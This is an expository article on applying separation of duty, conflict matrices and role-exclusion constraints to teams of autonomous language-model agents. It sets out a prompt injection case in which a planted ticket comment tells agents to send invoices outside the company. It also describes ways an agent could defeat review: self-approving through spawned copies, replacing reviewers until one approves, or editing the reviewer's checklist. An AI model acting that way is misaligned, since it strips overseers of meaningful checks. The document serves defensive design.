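# Separation of duty and conflict-of-interest constraints when assigning roles to autonomous agents

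## What separation of duty is and why it exists

Separation of duty means dividing a sensitive task among several parties so that none of them can complete it alone. Accountants, who usually call it segregation of duties, apply it to payments by not letting the person who pays an invoice also audit it. On software teams, the person who writes a change to a program does not also approve it. Agents built on language models (programs that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and using other software) now do both kinds of work, and whoever sets them up has to decide which duties one agent may hold.

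Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after one man ran up losses on trades whose records he also controlled. Nick Leeson had joined its Singapore subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader. Barings had authorised him to do arbitrage, profiting from small price gaps between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, but he also bet, without authority, on where Japanese share and bond prices would go. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for each trade. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), this let him change the number and details of his trades after the fact, and he put the losses in secret accounts.

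The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told the Commons in July 1995 that Barings' hidden loss had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Closing out the remaining positions raised the loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. The group's recorded capital had been about £350 million. Barings' internal auditors had advised in 1994 that the trader should not run the back office, but Barings left him in charge of it.

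With a separate back office, Leeson would have needed somebody else to falsify the records or overlook what was in them. Splitting the two jobs would not have fixed everything, because the London office also sent money to Singapore without checking the requests. It believed it was lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up about £31 million in collateral. The Board of Banking Supervision, which ran the official inquiry, listed clear segregation of duties among its lessons for management.

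### The terms

A *duty* is a piece of work within a task, such as making a trade or settling it. A *permission* is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as posting entries to a particular account. A *role* is a named bundle of duties and permissions that an organisation can give to a person or an agent. The name may not show everything the role includes. Leeson's role was called "general manager", and it included both making trades and settling them.

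A *principal* is a party, human or artificial, that holds permissions and to which a system attributes actions. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". *Separation of duty* is the requirement that completing a sensitive task take at least a stated number of distinct parties, often two.

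A party has a *conflict of interest* when another duty, a stake or knowledge gives it a reason, or a tendency, to judge wrongly in the duty at hand. Leeson's conflict came from his other duty, since honest settlement would have exposed his trading. *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, describes a rule for conflicts that come from knowledge, the "Chinese Wall" that Brewer and Nash published in 1989 for consultancies. Under this rule, an analyst who has worked for one oil company may go on to advise a bank, but not a second oil company, because even an honest analyst could be influenced by what she has already read.

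Separating duties does not always remove a conflict of interest. Gordon Brown, answering Clarke for the opposition, pointed out that the pay of senior Barings executives depended heavily on profits from derivatives, which Leeson traded. Those executives were separate principals from Leeson and could question his results, but they had a financial interest in not doing so.

### Two purposes with different conditions

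Separation of duty increases the number of parties who must collude to commit a deliberate wrong. It also gives a second party the chance to catch honest mistakes. These two purposes depend on different conditions, so an arrangement can serve one without serving the other. People tend to confuse them because requiring a second person's approval often serves both.

Separation of duty protects against deliberate wrongdoing as long as the parties do not collude. A thief who needs a second signature has to find an accomplice and risk being refused or reported. It protects against mistakes as long as the second party does not make the same errors as the first, whether or not they are honest. Two honest clerks who check invoices against the same outdated price list make theft hard but miss every wrong price. If the clerks had quite different training, they would correct each other's mistakes even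 while stealing together, but the firm would have no protection against the theft.

An invented example shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose a writer makes a harmful mistake in 10 of every 100 software changes, and a reviewer misses one mistake in five, whatever its kind. Then 2 of every 100 changes are released with a mistake. Now suppose half of the writer's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares and so never catches. The reviewer misses all five of those and one of the other five, so 6 of every 100 changes are released with a mistake. The reviewer is equally honest in both cases, and the organisation chart is the same.

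Using a separate firm does not guarantee a better judgement either. Coopers and Lybrand Singapore, the subsidiary's outside auditor, called the subsidiary's controls satisfactory for 1994, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the missing segregation of duties.

Recent designs for agents draw on both purposes but do not always distinguish them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) starts from mistakes. A language model can hallucinate (present falsehoods as facts) or drift from its objective, and no component should be able to turn such an error into an action by itself. In the paper's scheme, agents propose actions, a rule engine decides on them under signed policies, and another layer issues the token that lets an approved action proceed. But the condition it attaches concerns collusion, since the split has value only if these powers cannot combine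 to get round the policies. The rule engine also partly meets the other condition, because fixed rules do not hallucinate, though they catch only the errors that somebody thought to write a rule about.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system splits work between two parties so that neither can complete a harmful action alone. An agent can grant rights to agents it has started but never to itself, and in one arrangement the agent that builds a program cannot run it. These limits are a real obstacle to an agent that has gone wrong or that an attacker controls, but they offer much less protection against a bug that both the builder and the runner would miss.

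### Where the idea comes from

Bookkeepers practised separation of duty for centuries before anyone wrote a formal model of it. *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson's textbook, traces this history in the chapter *Banking and Bookkeeping*. Jewish merchants in twelfth-century Cairo left double-entry records, and the first book on the method appeared in 1494. Firms were outgrowing the families that owned them and had to hire managers whom no relative could watch. Under double entry, every transaction goes into two books. A $100 sale on credit is recorded as a credit in the sales account and a debit in receivables, and the books must sum to zero at the end of each day. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the two books, so a clerk who falsified one needed a colleague to falsify the other. Firms also used unannounced audits as a further check.

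Anderson distinguishes two ways of dividing a task. In dual control, two or more principals authorise the same act together, as when two officers must turn keys in consoles too far apart for either to reach both. In functional separation, different people handle complementary stages of the task. For example, a manager decides on a purchase, a clerk in another department raises the order, the store records the delivery, an accounts clerk matches the invoice against the order and delivery, and the accounts manager signs the cheque. Software changes mostly follow this second pattern. At banks, an internal auditor scrutinised the programmers' code, a separate department tested it, and the machines that ran it were kept free of programming tools.

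Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security as "separation of privilege", one of their eight design principles. They credit Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because distinct programs, organisations or individuals can then hold the keys. Once the keys are held separately, no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. The principle therefore addressed both accident and deception from the start, and it already allowed for a program to hold one of the keys.

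In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, an accountant, made separation of duty central to a model of commercial security. Their model came from bookkeeping and dealt with integrity, whereas the best-known military models of the time dealt with secrecy, meaning who may read what. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, only approved procedures may change protected data such as a ledger, and other procedures check that the data are valid, for example that the books balance. Each permission is a triple of a user, a procedure and a data item, and the triples together must enforce separation of duty. Each procedure also writes enough to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a meeting that four organizations sponsored in October 1987 in response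 to Clark and Wilson's paper.

*Banking and Bookkeeping* points out two gaps in the model. First, the model requires an "appropriate" separation of duty without saying what that is, which later work on formal rules tried to define. Second, it preserves balance without ensuring correctness, so the books still balance when a clerk pays cash into the wrong customer's account.

### What counts as a party when the parties are agents

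*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines a language-model agent as a general-purpose language model combined with software scaffolding that lets it interact with an environment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an agent in security terms, as a process that holds credentials and takes consequential actions on a person's behalf.

Four things that are combined in a human employee are separate in a system of autonomous agents. The *underlying model* is the trained network, which thousands of agents can share. An *agent instance* is one running copy, with its own memory and context (the text the model processes as it works). Its *credentials* are the keys and tokens that other systems use to identify it and determine what it may do. The *orchestrating program* starts instances, assigns their tasks and often supplies their credentials. It may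 be ordinary code or another agent.

The number of separate parties in a team of five instances depends on whether the aim is to guard against mistakes or deliberate wrongdoing. For mistakes, the underlying models and contexts matter, because five copies of one model reading the same notes may well miss the same errors. For deliberate wrongdoing, the count depends on what each credential permits and who controls it, so five instances that use one credential are a single principal even if they have different names.

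Collusion also needs no agreement between agents. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore requires a system to keep an agent within its delegated authority even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. If a writer and a reviewer read the same poisoned document, one attacker may steer both, even though they are separate principals with separate credentials. Among people, dishonesty and a tendency to make the same errors are fairly separate problems, but a weakness shared by copies of a model can defeat both purposes of separation of duty, preventing fraud and catching errors, at once.

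Adding agents does not by itself separate duties. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) treats the user who approves requests, the assistant that carries them out and a model-based reviewer as distinct principals, provided that the system can attribute each one's contribution. It also distinguishes separating authority from replicating it. In a bank where a case handler can pay clients directly, hiring a second such handler replicates the authority, because each can still pay alone. Requiring a payment reviewer's approval separates it. Agents that start copies of themselves often replicate authority.

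In practice one agent tends to collect several roles, partly because a language model can change its specialism at once, as Dochkina (2026) notes in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, while a person needs years to become both a programmer and an auditor. In her experiments, eight agents came up with 5,006 distinct roles, and results were about 14% better when agents chose their own roles in a fixed speaking order than when one agent assigned them. This supports flexible roles where the aim is good output. But by "role" she meant a specialism, and she measured solution quality, as graded by another model, so her results don't settle whether an agent should have permission to approve its own work.

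Convenience also favors combining duties in one agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises teams to start with the simplest arrangement that could work, and warns that details get lost when agents relay findings through a coordinator. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the main agent writes code, edits files and runs commands itself, and uses subagents mainly to search and investigate. *Delegation Without Trust* criticizes common frameworks for delegating to sub-agents without narrowing their permissions. As a result, an instance labeled "reviewer" can end up with all the writer's permissions.

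### A software change in five duties

Suppose a team of agents maintains a company's invoicing program, and someone files a ticket (a written request) saying that the program rounds tax incorrectly. Correcting the program and keeping its history trustworthy involves five duties.

| Duty | What the agent does | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Edits the code to meet the request | Change a working copy of the code |
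| Test | Writes and runs checks on the new behaviour | Run the code in an isolated environment |
| Review | Reads the change and accepts or rejects it | Record an approval |
| Deploy | Puts the approved version into service | Change the live system |
| Audit | Checks afterwards that what is running is what the reviewer approved, and how it got there | Read the logs and the live system |

An orchestrating program starts an instance for each duty, or one instance for all five. People can hold any of the roles as well.

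Suppose the ticket is meant to require rounding tax once, on the invoice total, but the agent writing the code thinks it means once per line. If the same instance also writes the tests, they will probably check for rounding per line, and the faulty code will pass. A separate tester working only from the ticket may read it correctly, though this is less likely if the wording misleads every copy of that model in the same way. Anthropic also warns that a checking agent with no criteria beyond whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets.

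Suppose instead that an attacker adds a comment to the ticket telling any agent that reads it to send copies of all invoices to an outside address, and the writer obeys. If the writer's credentials only let it change the working copy, the attacker still has to get the change past a reviewer and a deployer. If they also cover approval and deployment, hijacking the writer is enough to get the change deployed. If they also let it edit the deployment log, it can both act and write the record of what it did, as Leeson could in Singapore.

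## Listing the duties and marking which ones conflict

Before assigning the five duties in the invoicing example, the team has to know which of them one agent may safely hold together. Auditors work this out with a conflict matrix, a table that lists every duty in both its rows and its columns and marks each pair that one party should not hold. To fill it in, they consider what a party holding both duties in a pair could do and then hide. *Implementing Segregation of Duties* (Ferroni, 2016) states the usual test, that nobody's normal work should put them in a position "both to perpetrate and to conceal errors or fraud". Concealment matters because a clerk who can steal but cannot alter the books will probably be caught.

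Ferroni, a security consultant, later set out the whole procedure in *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* (2022). The analyst lists the actors and their activities, sorts the activities into types of duty, builds the matrix, and then deals with each conflict. If one actor does several things of the same type to the same asset, a single row covers them. It helps to record the harm behind each marked conflict, because somebody will eventually ask for an exception. Only half the matrix needs filling in, since holding duties A and B is the same as holding B and A.

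### The four accounting duties

Accountants sort duties into authorising, holding assets (custody), recording and checking. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook* illustrates this with four employees of a local government. Robert takes in cash but cannot change the ledger or move money between accounts. His three colleagues keep the records, check the deposits and transfer funds, but none of them has access to customers' payments. If Robert could also edit the ledger, he could pocket a payment and adjust the customer's account to match.

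Software fits this scheme reasonably well. Ferroni classes developers' work as recording, because they create the item that others will authorise, and operations work as custody of the live system. Review then counts as authorisation, and testing and auditing both count as checking. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rules that the US government's audit office sets for federal agencies, use much the same four groups for transactions. They also suggest separating design, testing and implementation for computer systems.

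Two duties conflict only when they concern the same asset. Ferroni describes two employees who both record and authorise transactions, but each authorises only those the other recorded. Similarly, an agent that wrote the tax-rounding change could review a colleague's change to the invoice layout. But assets that look separate may overlap. If the layout change also moves the rounding code to a new file, the reviewer is partly checking its own work.

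### How conflicts arise

The most obvious conflict is between writing something and reviewing it. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system that controls which documents agents may rely on. In the system's governed mode, an author must not publish their own version of a document, even if they have a reviewer's rights. But checking that the author and publisher have different names may not be enough when they are agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an industry analysis saying that humans cannot approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other". For example, an agent that wrote a change could start a second instance, with a different name and credentials, and tell it to approve the change.

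A party can also set the standard others will use to judge it. Suppose the agent that wrote the tax change can edit the reviewer's checklist, and it deletes the item on rounding. The reviewer then follows the checklist and passes the faulty code. To guard against this, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* lets the results of agents' actions inform later policies but leaves revisions to a governing body that includes people.

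A program owns nothing, so its stake in a result is harder to identify. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) locates that stake in what developers optimise. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but in a commercial assistant tuned to keep people using it, current methods struggle to separate the company's interest from the assistant's judgement. The equivalent in the software team would be a reviewer tuned to maximise the number of changes released per day. The paper recommends that developers remove the conflict if they can, otherwise keep it from affecting the judgement, and stop the activity if neither is possible.

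An agent may serve two clients with opposed interests, such as a company and its customer in a billing dispute. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) considers an agent that receives opposite demands from two stakeholders, and proposes passing the decision elsewhere, such as to human review. Giving each client its own agent would also help, as long as someone else settles the dispute.

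Finally, a reviewer may depend on the party it reviews, for example when the writer decides what the reviewer reads, how much computing time it gets, or whether it keeps running.

The international ethics code for accountants (IESBA, 2025) lists five threats to an accountant's judgement and also applies them to auditors' independence. The threats overlap with these conflicts, but IESBA, the profession's ethics board, wrote them for people.

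| Threat | For an accountant | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Failing to evaluate properly earlier work, one's own or a colleague's, on which the current work relies | Carries over, and another instance can take the colleague's place |
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences judgement | The money does not carry over, but training or scoring that rewards one verdict does |
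| Advocacy | Promoting a client's position at the cost of objectivity | Carries over if the instructions give the agent a side, such as getting a change released |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship breeds too much sympathy | Mostly absent in an instance that starts fresh, but possible in one that keeps its memory |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters objective action | Fear of dismissal may not carry over, but the power to replace a reviewer does |

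The self-review threat can also come from tools. IESBA gives the example of technology designed using the accountant's own knowledge or judgement. An automatic checker that the writer built would be similar, so running it does not count as a second opinion.

### When the plant chooses its auditor

The best evidence on reviewers who depend on the people they review comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three consecutive years and allowed the regulator to decertify them for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, even though the measurements and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

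Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 to go on choosing their auditors. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
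- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

At plants that chose their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance with a pollution limit. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. New rules, under which plants no longer chose their auditors, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them, so the drop wasn't only due to more honest firms joining the scheme. Plants under the new rules also polluted less.

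Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. The experiment also cannot show how much of the 80% drop came from taking away the plant's choice, because the researchers introduced all four changes together and measured only their combined effect. They expected random assignment to do little if the fee didn't cover the measurements, and repeat measurements to do less if a reputation for leniency still won business. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, the regulator brought in random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015.

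An agent that can replace its own reviewer is in much the same position as a plant that can choose its own auditor. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a particular faulty change one time in five, and the agent that wrote it can start a new reviewer after each rejection. If the reviewers err independently, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The agent only has to keep trying until one approves, so this can happen even when no reviewer is corrupt or afraid.

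The incentives apply less neatly to agents. Gujarat's auditors had future business to protect, but a reviewing instance that ends with its task has none, so paying for accuracy has no direct counterpart except in training. A writer that composes the reviewer's prompt also has more control than a plant had. A plant could pay for a favourable report, but the writer can decide which files the reviewer sees and tell it what to ignore. The experiment is strong evidence about people and a good reason for caution with agents, but it doesn't justify expecting the 80% figure to hold for them.

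Much of the remedy transfers to agents. The orchestrating program, or a person, can choose the reviewer and write its prompt without the writer's involvement. The program or person can also allow enough computing time for the reviewer to run the code, much as the flat fee covered the cost of measuring. Another reviewer can then recheck a random sample of approvals.

### The matrix for the software team

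The pairwise test gives eight conflicts among the ten pairs of duties in one software change. An X means that no party should hold both duties, and "may combine" means that one party can hold both.

| | Test | Review | Deploy | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | X | X | X | X |
| Test | | may combine | may combine | X |
| Review | | | X | X |
| Deploy | | | | X |

Writing code conflicts with testing it because the writer would probably repeat its own misreading in the tests, as in the rounding example, and a hijacked writer can leave out the test that would expose it. Writing also conflicts with review because the writer could approve its own mistake or its own planted code.

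A party that both writes and deploys code could deploy code that no reviewer has seen, or alter the approved version before deploying it. *L3M* prevents such alteration in one of its arrangements, where the agent that runs a program receives it by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the exact contents, and cannot change it. Ferroni separates developers from operations staff to reduce the risk of fraud and malpractice.

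The conflict between review and deployment is less obvious, because a party with only those duties cannot write code. But it could approve and deploy a version that another reviewer had rejected. If the duties are separate, the deployer can refuse to deploy anything that lacks somebody else's approval.

Auditing conflicts with all four of the other duties because the auditor checks how each was done:

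- An auditor that wrote the change may repeat its original misunderstanding, or keep quiet about code it planted.
- One that tested the change could report tests that it never ran.
- One that reviewed it would be judging whether its own approval was sound.
- One that deployed it could put the wrong version into service and then certify that it was the right one.

The two unmarked pairs are judgement calls. Testing and review both check the writer's work, and Ferroni notes that organisations often give authorisation and verification to the same authority. But a reviewer is less likely to notice gaps in tests it wrote itself. A tester that also deploys still needs another party's code and another party's approval, so it can do little harm alone. However, GAO suggests separating design, testing and implementation, and a team that handles large payments might reasonably mark testing and deployment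 as conflicting too.

Ferroni's 2022 guide uses a spreadsheet formula to mark every pair of duties that are of different types, then has the analyst look for marks that pose no real risk. In this table, the formula would wrongly mark both of the pairs that may be combined. It would also miss the conflict between testing and auditing, because both count as checking. The missed conflict is the worse error, since the analyst will be reviewing the marked cells and may never return to a blank one.

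The five duties also leave out choosing the reviewer, setting the review criteria and granting permissions. All three should conflict with writing, but a matrix without rows for them will not show when the writer holds them. Ferroni's 2016 model includes a class of management duties, such as granting and revoking rights, for this reason. An agent's stake in the result doesn't belong to any pair of duties, so the team has to record it for that agent. Conflicts created by what an agent has already seen need rules about its history.

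Some conflicts will remain because separating the duties costs too much or because there are too few parties to divide them among. Ferroni's project listed more than 80 potential conflicts, each with compensating controls (other checks that reduce the risk). For instance, if the same agent has to write and test the code, a person could check the tests against the ticket.

### Deriving roles from a model of the work

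The matrix shows which duties to keep apart, but the team still has to bundle the rest into roles. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a procedure for this. A human expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field, the processes they go through and the rules that apply. A language model then derives the roles:

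1. List every process in the ontology.
2. For each process, list all the data it has to read or write, which Sterling calls its state footprint.
3. Group processes whose footprints substantially overlap.
4. Make each group a role, with access to the group's combined data.
5. Check that no role can reach data its processes don't need, and split the role if it can.

Sterling applied it to the billing of drug tests under an Arizona health programme. This produced three agents, for laboratory orders, billing and patients' clinical status, each of which sees only its own part of the data. A positive test can change how many further tests the programme covers, so a billing agent that has not seen the result may wrongly treat the next test as covered. To prevent this, the agents only propose changes to the shared data. A "meta-agent" that sees everything checks each proposal against fixed rules,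 and only it can make the changes. Sterling reports using ontologies to derive agents in seven fields, which he calls a small sample.

The procedure limits what each agent can reach but does not check for conflicts of duty, and it could create them on the software team. Writing, testing and reviewing all involve reading the ticket and the code, so their footprints overlap heavily. Step 3 might well put them in one role, and that role would pass step 5 because each process does need that data. The team can fix this by checking the conflict matrix before merging any two processes and keeping them separate if the pair is marked.

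Sterling's second procedure derives the fixed rules, partly from the conditions that must hold before a process can start. In his model of how security flaws become public, one such rule normally forbids disclosing a flaw before a fix is released. A similar rule for the software team would be that no change goes live without approval. That rule sets the order of the work but not who does it, so a writer that approved its own change would satisfy it.

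## Writing the separation rules

The simplest rule about who does the work sets a minimum number of parties. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, write such a policy as

ssod({p₁, …, pₙ}, k)

where p₁ to pₙ are the permissions that a sensitive task needs, and k is a whole number from 2 to n. A system satisfies the policy if no k − 1 parties together hold all n permissions, so completing the task takes at least k parties. In the invoicing example, the sensitive task is putting a change into service, which needs permission to write, test, review and deploy. Under ssod({write, test, review, deploy}, 2), no agent can do all of that alone.

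This policy still lets one agent write, test and approve a change, provided a second agent deploys it. To prevent that, each X in the conflict matrix needs its own policy, such as ssod({write, review}, 2). Li and colleagues combine policies in the same way for a purchasing task with four steps: ordering goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. Their first policy requires at least three people for the four steps. With that policy alone, one person could order the goods and authorise payment while two others did the rest, so a second policy requires different people for ordering and authorising payment.

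### Objectives and mechanisms

Most systems do not check a policy like this directly. They limit which roles a party may hold, using a mutual exclusion constraint:

smer({r₁, …, rₘ}, t)

This means that no party may hold t or more of the m listed roles, where t is at least 2. If each duty in the software team has its own role, three constraints cover all eight conflicts in the matrix:

- smer({Writer, Reviewer, Deployer, Auditor}, 2)
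- smer({Writer, Tester}, 2)
- smer({Tester, Auditor}, 2)

The first constraint covers six pairs, and the other two cover one each.

Li and colleagues call the ssod policy an objective and the smer constraint a mechanism for reaching it. They complain that much of the literature calls both "separation of duty". The objective concerns permissions and groups of parties, whereas the constraint restricts only the roles of one party at a time. People who confuse the two may write constraints without stating what they are for, and may keep trusting a constraint after a change in the roles has made it useless.

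For example, suppose the Writer, Tester, Reviewer and Deployer roles carry one permission each, and no party may hold t or more of these roles. Each party can then hold at most t − 1 roles, so covering all four permissions takes at least 4/(t − 1) parties, rounded up. Now suppose somebody gives the Deployer role permission to review as well, perhaps so that urgent fixes can go out at night. The Writer, Tester and Deployer roles now include all four permissions, so 3/(t − 1) parties, rounded up, are enough.

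| Constraint on the four roles | Parties needed at first | Parties needed once Deployer can also review |
|---|---|---|
| No party may hold two | 4 | 3 |
| No party may hold three | 2 | 2 |
| No party may hold all four | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, an agent with the Writer, Tester and Deployer roles can now do everything alone. Nobody has changed the constraint or given the agent a new role, so a check of the constraint still passes. The three constraints taken from the matrix would prevent this because they never let a writer deploy, but they would not stop a deployer from approving a version that the reviewer had rejected.

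Users can also gain conflicting permissions through roles that no constraint mentions. Kuhn (1997), in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, describes two exclusive roles, P and Q, where Q has two permissions. If role R has one of those permissions and role S has the other, someone in P can take R and S and get everything Q offers. Kuhn proposes that a permission belonging to an exclusive role should belong to no other role. He proves that if this rule holds and no one is assigned two exclusive roles, no single user can hold every permission for a task whose permissions are split between such roles.

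Kuhn also shows that once any two roles are exclusive, no role can include both, so a system with exclusive roles cannot have an all-powerful "root" role. In a team of agents, the orchestrating program may well have a root role in practice, because it often holds every credential it hands out.

Constraints can be too strict as well as too weak. Chen and Li (2006), in *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty*, compare several sets of constraints meant to stop any single user from holding all four of a task's permissions. One set allows a combination of three roles that together carry all four. Another blocks every unsafe combination, but also blocks a user who would hold only three permissions. A third makes two junior roles mutually exclusive even though a senior role includes both, so nobody can hold the senior role. Similarly, no agent could hold a lead role that inherits both Writer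 and Reviewer if those two roles were mutually exclusive.

The simplest solution is to make every pair of roles mutually exclusive. Li and colleagues prove that this works whenever any set of exclusion constraints would, though it is often stricter than necessary. No set of exclusion constraints works if a single role holds every permission.

### How hard the rules are to check

There are three different things to check, and Li and colleagues work out how hard each one is.

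| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the current assignment of roles meet the objective? | coNP-complete |
| Does it satisfy the constraints? | Efficient |
| Do the constraints guarantee the objective under every possible assignment? | coNP-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every large case. For the first question, the proof would be a list of k − 1 parties who together hold all the permissions. Finding such a list amounts to the set covering problem of picking a few sets that together contain every item.

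A simple program can try every group of k − 1 parties. If k is 2, it checks each party once. If k is 5 and there are 1,000 parties, it must try about 41 billion groups of four. The work grows quickly with k but much more slowly with the number of parties or roles, so policies that require two or three parties are usually easy to check.

Checking the constraints is easy because the program only has to count each party's roles. The third question is harder because it covers every assignment anyone might make later. It is coNP-complete even in arguably the simplest case, where the constraints only make pairs of roles exclusive and the objective is that nobody holds all the permissions alone. Li and colleagues call this "quite surprising", since people had used such constraints for years without asking whether they achieved their purpose. They also show how to turn the question into satisfiability,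 a standard logic problem that existing programs solve quickly in most cases.

These results are no obstacle for a small team. Five roles allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so a program can list them all, discard those the constraints forbid, and test whether any remaining combination includes every permission. Forty roles would allow more than a trillion combinations. The team should repeat the check whenever a role gains a permission, which would have caught the problem with the Deployer role.

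One argument for using constraints in large organisations is that people change roles far more often than roles change permissions. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Checking the constraints for each new assignment takes little computation, and the more demanding check is needed only when the roles change. A system that starts thousands of short-lived agents in five roles would benefit even more. But when k is 2, the orchestrating program can check the objective directly before it gives an agent a role, by adding up that agent's permissions. This direct check is worth running as well, because it catches violations that the constraints miss.

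Both kinds of check depend on a complete list of permissions. Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never implies holding another, which may be false for agents that can run commands. A tester that can run any program on a machine that stores the deployment key can also deploy, even if its only listed permission is to test.

### Static and dynamic rules

The usual definitions of static and dynamic separation come from work at NIST, the US standards institute. Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard*, write each rule as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. The two kinds of rule apply at different moments:

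- **Static separation:** no user may be assigned n or more roles from the set.
- **Dynamic separation:** no user may activate n or more roles from the set in one session.

The static rule is the same as the statically mutually exclusive roles (SMER) constraint. A session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of their assigned roles in it. Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being for simplicity, but note that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Their proposal became an American national standard in 2004.

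Dynamic rules are more flexible. A team with few agents can assign the Writer and Reviewer roles to the same agent, as long as the agent never has both active in one session.

Li and colleagues object that dynamic rules do not separate duties. An agent can open a session as Writer, make a change, close the session, then open another as Reviewer and approve the change. It never has both roles active at once, so it breaks no rule. They also point out that a session has only one user. A task that needs two users must therefore take at least two sessions, so a limit within each session cannot ensure that different users take part. In their view, dynamic rules serve the principle of least privilege, that a party should have only the permissions it needs for the work at hand.

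Ferraiolo and colleagues give least privilege as a reason for dynamic rules too. Their general description mentions limits "within or across a user's sessions". Limits across sessions might have answered the objection, but the formal definition in the 2004 standard, as Li, Byun and Bertino quote it in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, counts only the roles active in a single session.

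Dynamic rules still have some use for agents. An attacker who hijacks a writing session through a poisoned ticket cannot use that session to approve the change. This protection may not last if the agent keeps its context when it switches to reviewing, because the attacker's text will still be there. The agent should therefore start each new role with an empty context.

A stricter version allows only one role per session, and Li, Byun and Bertino argue that the standard should accommodate it. Anyone who wants to combine two roles has to create a new role that includes both, which makes a role with too much power easier to spot. The one-role limit suits agents well because an orchestrating program can easily start a separate instance for each role.

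Static rules can also fail if roles change during a task. Li and colleagues describe Bob, who has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with one to authorise payments, so Bob can pay for his own order even though he never held both permissions at once. The same thing happens when an orchestrating program turns an idle writer into a reviewer while the writer's own change is still waiting for approval. The program can prevent this by closing all the writer's open changes before switching the writer's role, or by keeping a record of who did what.

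### Rules that depend on history

Sandhu (1988) proposed attaching that record to the object being worked on. His *transaction control expression* lists the steps an object must go through and the role that may perform each one. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives three steps for a cheque voucher: a clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. As each person performs a step, the system replaces the role listed for that step with the person's name.

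| Step | At the start | After two steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | clerk | Tom | Tom |
| Approve | supervisor | Dick | Dick |
| Issue | clerk | clerk | Harry |

Three different people must prepare the voucher, approve it, and issue the cheque. If Tom prepares a voucher and Dick approves it, the system blocks Tom from issuing the cheque, even though he is a clerk. He can still issue cheques on vouchers that other people prepared.

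Sandhu distinguishes short-lived objects, such as vouchers, from long-lived ones, such as accounts. A voucher goes through only a few steps, so it can carry its whole history. An account may have hundreds of entries in a firm with a few dozen clerks, and requiring a different clerk for each entry would halt work. His solution is to let people change accounts only by processing vouchers. Similarly, a software change can carry its full history, and agents should be able to alter the live program only through changes that have completed the required steps.

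In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, Nash and Poland (1990) explain why businesses need this kind of rule. Suppose clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. A static rule would keep each group to its own step. In practice, a purchasing officer may enter invoices to clear a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but no one performs two steps on the same invoice. Under their rule, a user may perform a step on an item only if the user has permission for that type of step and has performed no other step on that item.

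To enforce the separation rules, the system gives each item a label with a space for every type of step. Each space holds the name of the user who took the step, or a marker showing that nobody has taken it yet or that the item doesn't allow it. If someone changes the data in a way that invalidates an earlier step, the system resets that step to "not yet executed", and someone must repeat it.

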